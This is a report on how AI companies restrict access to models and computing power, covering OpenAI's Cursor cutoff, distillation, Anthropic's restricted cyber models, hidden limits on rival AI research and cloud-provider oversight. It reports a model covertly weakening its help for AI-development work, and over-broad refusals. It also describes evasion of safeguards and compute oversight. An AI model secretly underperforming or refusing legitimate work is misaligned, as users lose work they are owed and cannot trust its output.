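SpaceX became a competitor of OpenAI when it merged with xAI in February 2026. On 14 August it completed its purchase of Cursor, one of the most popular AI coding tools and a major OpenAI customer. SpaceX and Cursor were already training a model together, as Nusca (2026) reports in *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*. Two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's contract on 12 November, the latest date the contract allowed. It also said it would not supply Cursor with new models in the meantime, including Astra, its next and strongest model.

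OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It cited the broken data contract with Twitter, which SpaceX now owns, and Musk's testimony that xAI had trained on OpenAI's outputs. It also said that more capable models gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used them. On 7 August it had warned that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. But IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of misusing its models.

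Cursor had good substitutes for OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled about 5 percent of user traffic, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Cursor also offered models from Anthropic and Google, and Grok 4.5, which it had developed with SpaceX's AI division. Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said Anthropic would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

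By a rough calculation, this left OpenAI little leverage. Suppose Cursor earned $2 billion a year and its revenue was proportional to traffic, so OpenAI's models brought in $100 million. If a fifth of that revenue disappeared because users left, and the other users switched models or brought their own keys, Cursor would lose $20 million a year, or 1 percent of its revenue, plus the cost of the change. That cost was probably low. At the software company Rippling, Anthropic's models did 57 percent of the engineers' AI coding work in May 2026 and OpenAI's did 16 percent, but by October OpenAI's were doing more than Anthropic's, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*.

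Truell had a reason to understate the loss, and many programmers on social media doubted the 5 percent figure. The figure also covered usage only of models that Cursor already had. If Astra turned out much better than its rivals, many more users would want it, and the annual loss would grow with each model that OpenAI withheld. The ban on future models was therefore probably a bigger threat than the November shutoff.

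OpenAI could also afford to carry out the threat. It would lose some sales, but IDC expected the withdrawal to strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, because Cursor was one of the main alternatives for programming with OpenAI's models. Some Cursor users would also have kept paying OpenAI directly through their own API keys. This weakens the argument that the cutoff was needed to protect OpenAI's outputs, because Cursor has routed those requests through its own servers, so its owner could still have seen the answers. Direct accounts would, however, have made it easier for OpenAI to trace misuse.

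On 12 November, OpenAI extended the deadline. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Constantin reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and that OpenAI says the deal strengthens protections on the use of its models and their outputs. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) adds that OpenAI expects the deal to bring Astra to more developers and businesses.

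The companies have not published the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much SpaceX conceded. If it accepted real limits on using the outputs to train Grok, OpenAI won a modest, specific concession that SpaceX could easily make, and weak leverage can be enough to win a concession of that kind. OpenAI also had reason to settle because Cursor brought it many paying users. The long notice period gave the companies time to negotiate, which Windsurf had not had.

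Anthropic had stronger contractual grounds than OpenAI to drop Cursor, and had blocked xAI only months before, but it did not do so. It had been renting computing capacity from SpaceX since May, which IDC and State of AI both suggest as a likely reason. Claude was also the most used model family in Cursor. Anthropic has not explained its decision. If IDC and State of AI are right, mutual dependence protected Cursor better than any contract clause did, and Anthropic's view of who counts as a competitor depended partly on what that competitor could withhold in return.

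### Distillation as a reason for exclusion

The most serious reason OpenAI gave for distrusting SpaceX was distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Distillation transfers some of the original model's abilities for far less than they cost to develop. IDC argues that Cursor would be an especially good source of outputs for distillation, because its users ask models to write, debug and review code and to carry out long tasks with tools. The answers are close to what a company needs to train its own coding model.

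In April 2026, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk admitted that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. This is the best evidence for OpenAI's concern and makes it reasonable, but it is evidence about xAI's conduct, not Cursor's. OpenAI also points out that xAI's own terms contain similar restrictions. Still, OpenAI was punishing Cursor for what Cursor's new owner had done elsewhere, to prevent a breach that had not yet happened.

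In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used disguised routes to get around OpenAI's access restrictions. The same month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

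Anthropic said it had identified Moonshot partly from request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Only Anthropic holds the logs, so outsiders cannot check these attributions. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a tiny part of the data for training a large model, but carefully chosen examples of reasoning can be much more useful than ordinary text.

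Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies it accused of these campaigns already had no legitimate access and used resellers and false accounts instead. Cutoffs work best against customers who use their real names, such as Cursor, because a hidden user loses only the accounts that the developer finds and can open others.

Lawsuits may not help developers much against distillation. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that many restrictions in AI terms of use are probably difficult to enforce, partly because copyright is unlikely to protect a model's outputs. A developer would then have to rely on contract law, which has the same weaknesses here as against scrapers. If they are right, closing accounts is the main remedy, which helps explain why developers do so on suspicion.

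Developers also argue that distillation is a safety risk, because a distilled model may copy a leading model's abilities in biology or hacking without its safeguards. Anyone can also remove safeguards from an open-weight model. This is a good reason to block anonymous accounts that collect dangerous answers in bulk, but it does not justify the full breadth of a no-compete clause, which also forbids customers from training a harmless, thoroughly tested competing model. A clause written only for safety would prohibit certain capabilities or require safeguards, whether or not the new model competes with the old one.

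Distillation disputes also have an awkward parallel in disputes over training data. Reddit accuses Anthropic of taking its users' text without permission, while Anthropic's terms forbid others to learn from Claude's answers. The cases differ legally, because a customer with an account has accepted a contract and a crawler's operator often has not. But the commercial interest is similar, since the holder of the valuable text wants to decide who may train on it.

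### Exclusion by country and owner

In September 2025, Anthropic began restricting customers based on their ownership as well as their conduct. It had already refused to sell in China, but Chinese companies could use Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. The new rule excludes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where Anthropic does not offer its products. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore loses access even if it has broken no other rule.

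Anthropic justified the rule by saying that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, that their use of Claude could help China's military, and that they could use distillation to develop competing models. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Giving up that much money makes the security reasons more believable. But the excluded companies include some of Anthropic's strongest competitors, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, so the rule also protects its future sales.

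The excluded companies could switch to other models, and the number of alternatives has grown since. The Chinese developer Zhipu quickly offered Claude's customers free usage and a cheaper coding plan if they switched to its models. Chinese developers had done the same when OpenAI blocked API traffic from China in July 2024. ByteDance's coding tool Trae stopped offering Claude in November 2025. Exclusion by country therefore gave Chinese developers customers they might otherwise have lost to Claude. The fraud that Anthropic described in 2026 shows that some developers still got access to Claude.

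### What cutoffs do to safety testing

Companies that test a rival's model learn things they could not learn from its published documents. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for safety, and each relaxed some of the safeguards that normally apply to outside users. They published the results on 27 August, less than four weeks after news that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help simulated users with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 percent of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more questions but made more errors.

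OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the revocation was unrelated to this exercise, and Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. The cutoff therefore did not immediately end cooperation. But the exercise shows how much formal testing depends on the goodwill of the tested company, which supplied the accounts, decided which safeguards to relax and could have stopped at any time.

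A testing exception gives a rival less freedom to test a model than open commercial access does. With an ordinary account, a rival can test a new model on release day, repeat the test after each update and publish an unflattering result without asking permission. Under an exception, it may have to explain its plans to the company it is testing, which can reject a test as competitive research. Neither Anthropic's public statements nor its no-compete clause defined the difference between permitted testing and competitive research. The two are hard to separate because the same thousand coding questions can be used to learn both how safely a model behaves and how a competitor could surpass it.

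Independent researchers face similar risks without a rival's resources. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argued that developers' terms and account suspensions discourage outsiders from looking for dangerous behaviour, and asked companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who test in good faith. A similar promise could cover rivals. It could separate testing accounts from commercial ones, so that a dispute over sales or ownership would not end the tests, and it could limit the number of requests and forbid training on the answers. A government institute or another third party could also hold the accounts and run the tests, so that competitors would not see the answers or decide whether to publish the results.

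## Releasing the strongest models only to selected users

Windsurf and Cursor were already using the models that their suppliers cut back or threatened to withdraw. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also began restricting access from the start, releasing their most capable hacking models only to users they had approved. The developer decides who may apply, what applicants must prove and how closely to monitor users. Everyone else gets a weaker or more restricted model.

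Both companies cited the risk of cyberattacks as their reason for limiting access. A model that finds a flaw in a company's software can help the company fix it or help a criminal break in, and the company and the criminal may send the model the same request. Since the request does not reveal its purpose, the developer checks who the user is.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. In Anthropic's own tests, the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

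Anthropic instead supplied the model through a programme for defenders. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the eleven launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

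Anthropic picked most of these organisations itself, though maintainers of open-source software could apply. On 2 June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that it selects organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

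### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February and extended it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). OpenAI wanted to grant access by objective criteria, such as automated identity checks, and wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". However, it gave only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work.

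By May the programme had three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published software flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working demonstration of an attack using the flaw. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the demonstration but would not run it against a live system. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, wrote a program to do so, and it tried that program on a local test system.

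In August OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak, with a Blue tier for most defenders and a Red tier for specialists. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models answered requests for help with advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, answered 95.0 percent of them, while the general model answered 2.0 percent with Blue access and 1.5 percent without it. The models differed much less in skill, and the general model did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on one test of finding and reporting flaws. Excluded users therefore lack mainly permission, which OpenAI can grant or withdraw without changing the underlying technology.

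Daybreak members accept monitoring, restrictions on use and legal declarations about their work, and individuals must log in with hardware security keys. OpenAI says on its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and confirmed that it was its first model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Organisations in Daybreak got Astra first, and paying customers were due to get it within days. OpenAI still kept its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

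### One model sold as two products

Anthropic had meanwhile opened part of its own restricted release to the public. On 9 June it began selling the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which anyone could buy, and as Claude Mythos 5, which had the limits on hacking lifted and went to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic also planned to give a few biology researchers a version with the biology and chemistry limits lifted. Both models cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

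Fable 5's limits depend on classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like part of a distillation campaign, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic included distillation because a model copied this way might lack safeguards.

Anthropic said that fewer than 5 percent of sessions triggered the switch, and admitted that the limits were broader than it wanted. Most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8, even harmless ones. Most flagged users are probably innocent. For example, if the classifiers flagged 4 percent of a million sessions and one session in 1,000 was malicious, at least 39,000 of the 40,000 flagged sessions would come from legitimate users. Checking identities lets a developer give some of those users the stronger model again.

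In early testing, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat the classifiers without finding a technique that unlocked a whole class of harmful behaviour, though the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards such a technique in a brief test. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company added a stricter classifier when it restored Fable 5 after a government order in June, and warned that this would flag more harmless coding and debugging.

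Customers also had to give up some privacy to use either model. Anthropic required all traffic to be stored for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds, so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on the data. By October some organisations had exemptions, and Anthropic was preparing a system that would let eligible customers store the data themselves.

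### The evidence for a head start

The safety argument for restricting Mythos Preview was that defenders could use a temporary lead to fix flaws before attackers had an equally good model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such a model within 6 to 12 months. The argument depends on how far ahead the model was and what the selected users did with the lead.

In AISI's independent tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected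 companies.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks after Mythos Preview, was about 3 months ahead. Mythos Preview's lead over the best public substitute was therefore roughly four months of ordinary progress, with a wide margin of error.

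The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations together disclosed 142 percent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic's credits had paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which saves human reviewers' time.

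The evidence therefore supports restricting help with exploiting flaws more strongly than restricting help with finding them. Fable 5's classifiers restrict both because Anthropic treats requests to find flaws as ambiguous. Defenders without special access lose help that older models could partly have given them, although attackers need to find flaws too.

The first partners, about 50 organisations, used their head start to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Anthropic said the bottleneck had become checking, disclosing and patching them. An unpatched flaw remains a danger however early defenders found it, so the benefit to the public depends on repairs, which take longer to measure.

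### Large partners and everyone else

Choosing organisations by how many people an attack on them could affect favours large ones. Several partners also sell security products, and smaller competitors had to do without the model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and points out that selection lets the laboratories limit the danger and still earn money from these models. Palo Alto Networks said that the newest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. If so, early access was very valuable to a security company, but nobody has yet measured whether the partners won customers from firms without it.

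OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, attacked Anthropic more broadly in an internal memo in April. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* quotes her as saying that Anthropic had built its story on fear, restriction and the belief that "a small group of elites" should be in charge of AI. Dresser was competing for the same customers, and she also accused Anthropic of inflating its revenue. OpenAI's broader access programme gave her criticism some substance, but OpenAI later also limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group.

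Anthropic had no immediate comment on the memo, but its public position was that the small circle was temporary. It said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, and suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing. It did widen access. In August it announced a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers and expanded defenders' access to Mythos 5, as reported in ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October it opened applications for three levels of access to its strongest models, under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

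| Level | Who can apply | Main checks | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Identity, purpose, account security | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Also proof of professional testing, background checks, controls on devices and networks | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations that test systems such as power grids | Also authority to test them, and a review with the US government | 25 | None |

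These rules address much of the complaint about size, since an independent researcher with a paid account can now apply for Mythos. But Glasswing members move straight to the top level, while newcomers go through an in-depth review. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Security companies need a separate approval to use this access for their own clients, and they cannot yet sell a product that lets clients prompt the model directly. The restriction has a safety reason, because Anthropic cannot vet those clients. It also limits how other companies can compete with Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning code.

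Under the October rules, Anthropic also uses access to change how customers behave. Members at every level must either replace their API keys at least every seven days or stop using API keys, and from 15 December even members at the lowest level must use phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic can impose these conditions because they are a small burden for applicants compared with the model's value to them.

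### Limits on building rival models

Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 described the three kinds of classifier, but a fourth safeguard appeared only in the 319-page system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests. This safeguard made Fable 5 less useful for developing leading AI models, including work on training systems and AI chips. Anthropic wrote that these limits would "not be visible to the user". It would weaken Fable 5's own help, for example by altering the instructions the model received, instead of passing the request to Opus 4.8. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

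Anthropic argued on safety grounds that Claude could speed up other developers, who might then build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit could also slow developers willing to break those terms.

The secrecy drew the most criticism. Customers who get a refusal know to try another model, but under a hidden limit they unknowingly pay for worse answers, and a researcher comparing models could mistake the limit for a lack of ability. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible limits on hacking and biology. He called the hidden ones "market entrenchment tactics" and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research as well.

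Anthropic apologised within two days and did what Lambert had asked. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and API customers would get a reason for a refusal. In a statement reproduced by Willison, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it, whereas a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner. Lambert welcomed the change but said it did not fully restore trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

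Anthropic kept the restriction. It said that bans on building competing systems were standard in the industry, and that it did not want Claude to help America's adversaries optimise their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Helping a Chinese chip designer is a specific national security concern, but the restriction also covers an American university group that trains its own model. Anthropic offered vetted security and biology researchers exemptions from the limits on their work, but its June statements offered none to AI developers with good safeguards. That omission is the best evidence that the restriction is also meant to protect Anthropic's lead.

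Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse arrangement. The laboratory with the best model would let everyone else use it to develop leading AI but would not do so itself. He argued that the frontier would then not advance. This would remove the leader's advantage, but it might not slow progress for long, because rivals could catch up and then pass the leader.

Anthropic's restriction probably slowed its largest rivals very little. OpenAI and Google have strong models, and other developers could send the same questions to GPT-5.5 or to an open-weight model. Small groups that build open models had more to lose, since they have fewer engineers to do the work Fable 5 would have helped with.

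## Withdrawing computing power: chip owners and cloud providers

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who may use their models, but they run those models largely on other companies' machines. A compute provider that closed a developer's account could take most of its products offline at once, a greater threat than losing any one dataset. No provider has publicly done this to a leading AI developer. The evidence for this leverage comes from contracts, a public warning by Elon Musk, and Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli military unit.

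### How developers get computing power

Google and Meta own most of the chips and data centres they use. They depend on suppliers to expand, but no outside provider can switch off the capacity they own. Building on that scale costs tens of billions of dollars, so most other developers rent computing power. Under an ordinary cloud contract, the provider owns the chips and the building, and the developer pays for capacity over months or years.

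Some arrangements fall between owning and renting. The Cape Fear Advisors newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Anthropic has a twenty-year lease on about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus run by the data-centre company TeraWulf. It also describes a separate company that bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that Google has also offered conditional support if Fluidstack, which is developing data centres for Anthropic, stops paying its rent. A rival with spare capacity can also rent it out, as SpaceX did in May 2026.

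### Why a running service is hard to move

Copying a model to another provider is easy because even a very large model fits in a few terabytes. Finding enough free chips is harder, because most of the world's best chips are already in use. A signed contract with a second provider may not help if the capacity isn't running yet. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has power and permits and is running.

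The replacement chips may also be a different kind. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Engineers tune a model's software for each type, so moving work between types can take weeks of rewriting and testing. Users expect the service to keep running during the move, so the developer pays for both the old and the new machines. A training run can resume from a saved copy, but it needs many thousands of chips on a fast network, so it cannot use scattered spare capacity.

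Suppose a developer serves its users with 100,000 chips and receives 90 days' notice that it will lose them. It finds 60,000 comparable chips elsewhere, and its engineers make the model 20 percent more efficient. It now has the equivalent of 72,000 chips, 28 percent fewer than it needs. It would probably cut free users first, so its revenue would fall by less than 28 percent, but it would also have to limit paying customers or raise prices until more capacity became available.

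### What a compute provider can do

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use compute providers to help enforce AI rules, much as they use banks to catch money launderers. A few providers serve most developers of the strongest models, and they already hold the relevant records and can cut off access. The paper gives providers four roles.

As a securer, the provider protects models and data from theft. Heim and colleagues thought that existing security could stop opportunistic attackers but not expert hackers working for a state. As a record keeper, it stores data on how much computing power each customer used, so that investigators can trace a dangerous model after an incident. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and whether their work matches what they declared. For example, a provider could demand proof that a developer had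 notified the government of a large training run before giving it access to the chips.

As an enforcer, the provider can refuse, slow, reduce or end access. Heim and colleagues add that providers could write safety conditions into their terms of service and enforce them without a new law. Providers can easily close an account, but they cannot identify and stop a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

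Each of these roles depends on knowing who the customer is. Providers collect names, payment details and login locations, which a determined customer can fake. The paper therefore recommends stricter know-your-customer checks, including a search for the company's ultimate owner, but only for the few customers who rent enough chips to train a leading model. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have required American providers to identify all foreign customers and report those who trained very large models. The rule did not cover American developers, who can create the same risks. It was still a proposal in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

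### What a provider can see without reading customers' data

| Information | What it reveals | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payments, login locations | Who the customer is | Often, with false details |
| Number of chips and hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the customer is training a model or serving users | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
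| How busy each chip is | The same, more precisely | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Code, data and the model itself | Which model it is, what it learned from and how the developer tested it | Providers do not normally look |

Billing records alone give a rough measure of the computing a customer has done:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × time × share of peak speed achieved

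Suppose a customer rents 40,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 34 percent of that on average. The total is about 1.06 × 10^26 operations, just above the 10^26 threshold for reporting a training run under the 2023 executive order. A provider that did not know how busy the chips were could still calculate an upper limit of about 3.1 × 10^26 operations by assuming they ran at full speed.

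The total computing power a customer uses does not show whether they trained one large model or five smaller ones, but patterns of use can help. Training keeps chips steadily busy, with regular exchanges of data between machines and little internet traffic, while demand from people using a finished model varies through the day. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which software used such data to tell apart ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the tasks themselves, under more uniform conditions than a commercial provider would face. Even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

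For safety commitments, the last row of the table matters most. A provider can tell that a customer has trained a very large model, but not whether the customer ran a promised test for help with biological weapons. Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing could solve this. Some chips have a protected area that can certify which program ran without revealing anything else, so a developer could prove that it had run a particular test on a particular model. Nobody had fully validated this in commercial use when they wrote. The certificate would also not show whether the developer had acted on a bad result.

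### How developers could avoid oversight

A developer could split a training run among several providers so that each one's share stays below the threshold. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult, because each new generation of models needs roughly ten times as much computing power as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would have to split the next one among more than ten providers, and few providers have enough chips.

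The argument is much weaker for a model just above the threshold. A developer can split a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations between just two providers and stay below 10^26 at each. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to monitor the rate of computing as well as the total, so that they notice a customer who trains part of a model with one provider and finishes it with another. They also propose that providers share information about suspicious customers, but warn that this raises privacy and antitrust problems.

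Developers that own their chips are a more serious problem for oversight than developers that split their work. When Google trains a model in its own data centres, the provider and the developer are the same company, so Google would have to report and punish itself. Heim and colleagues recommend outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and licence conditions for such cases. They have similar doubts about close partners, such as Microsoft and OpenAI or Amazon and Anthropic, because both sides profit from faster development. Developers could also move their work to countries with looser rules.

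Cloud enforcement would therefore bear hardest on developers that rent from companies with no stake in their success. That excludes several of the largest.

### The Colossus lease

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of capacity. Musk, whose Grok models compete with Claude, had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier. Anthropic was short of computing power and used the new capacity to raise its customers' usage limits.

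SpaceX had spare chips. *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes an analyst's estimate that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion. SpaceX had moved Grok's training to the newer Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had also struggled with delays and mismatched chips in trying to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres.

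Musk wrote on X that senior Anthropic staff had impressed him. He added that SpaceX could take back the computing power if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". The announcement did not mention this right, and Roytburg found it unclear whether the contract did. The programmer Willison, in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), presumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

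Later accounts described the lease differently:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Payment | Length and exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Anthropic's announcement | Not given | Not given |
| 20 May | SpaceX's stock-market filing | $1.25bn a month | To May 2029; either side can leave with 90 days' notice |
| Late May | Musk on X | Not given | 180 days; either side can cancel with 90 days' notice |
| 12 June | SpaceX's final prospectus | $1.25bn a month | To May 2029; 90 days' notice after the first three months |
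| 26 October | Anthropic's stock-market filing | About $3.1bn a month at full delivery | Into 2029; 90 days' notice from January and March 2027 |

The June prospectus suggests that Musk's description of the Colossus deal as a six-month lease was compatible with a three-year deal. The lease ran until May 2029 if nobody cancelled, but it had three fixed months followed by 90 days' notice, so it could end after about 180 days. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* treated the two accounts as contradictory. The guaranteed payments were also much smaller than the three-year total in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), since six months at the full rate comes to $7.5 billion.

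Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the capacity back if computing power became very scarce, so his reason for keeping a way out of the deal was at least partly commercial. He also promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp".

SpaceX also told the US securities regulator that losing Anthropic would do it little damage. Its lawyers wrote that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage, according to a letter quoted in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The lawyers had a reason to play down the contract's importance, since they were explaining why SpaceX had not published it. But if they were right, SpaceX could carry out a threat to cut Anthropic off without losing much money. By the third quarter, one unnamed customer supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue, about $5 billion, and Bloomberg reported that it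 was Anthropic. Replacing that much income would be harder if the shortage eased.

The ordinary exit clause gives Musk most of the power he claimed. Once the fixed period ends, SpaceX can give notice without showing that Claude has harmed anyone. A separate harm clause would add to that power only if it let SpaceX cut off Anthropic immediately or during the fixed period. The exit terms that Cape Fear Advisors quote from both companies' filings include no such clause.

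Musk's statement is weak as a safety condition because he did not define harm, name an independent judge or require any test, so Anthropic cannot know what it must do to keep its chips. He also owns a competitor that would gain customers if Claude went offline. The lease may still have influenced Anthropic without an explicit threat, since it is a likely reason Anthropic kept supplying Cursor after SpaceX bought Cursor.

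### Anthropic's dependence on its suppliers

By October the lease had grown well beyond Colossus 1. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion and expected the last of the capacity in December. Neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, so the earliest they could end is April and the end of May 2027, respectively. This protects Anthropic for longer than the June terms, under which SpaceX could have ended the supply by early November 2026.

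Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports from Anthropic's October filing that the company has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing. At least $389.9 billion of this goes to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft. The maximum commitment to SpaceX is about a quarter of the total. All four companies develop their own AI models, so Anthropic relies on competitors for most of its computing power.

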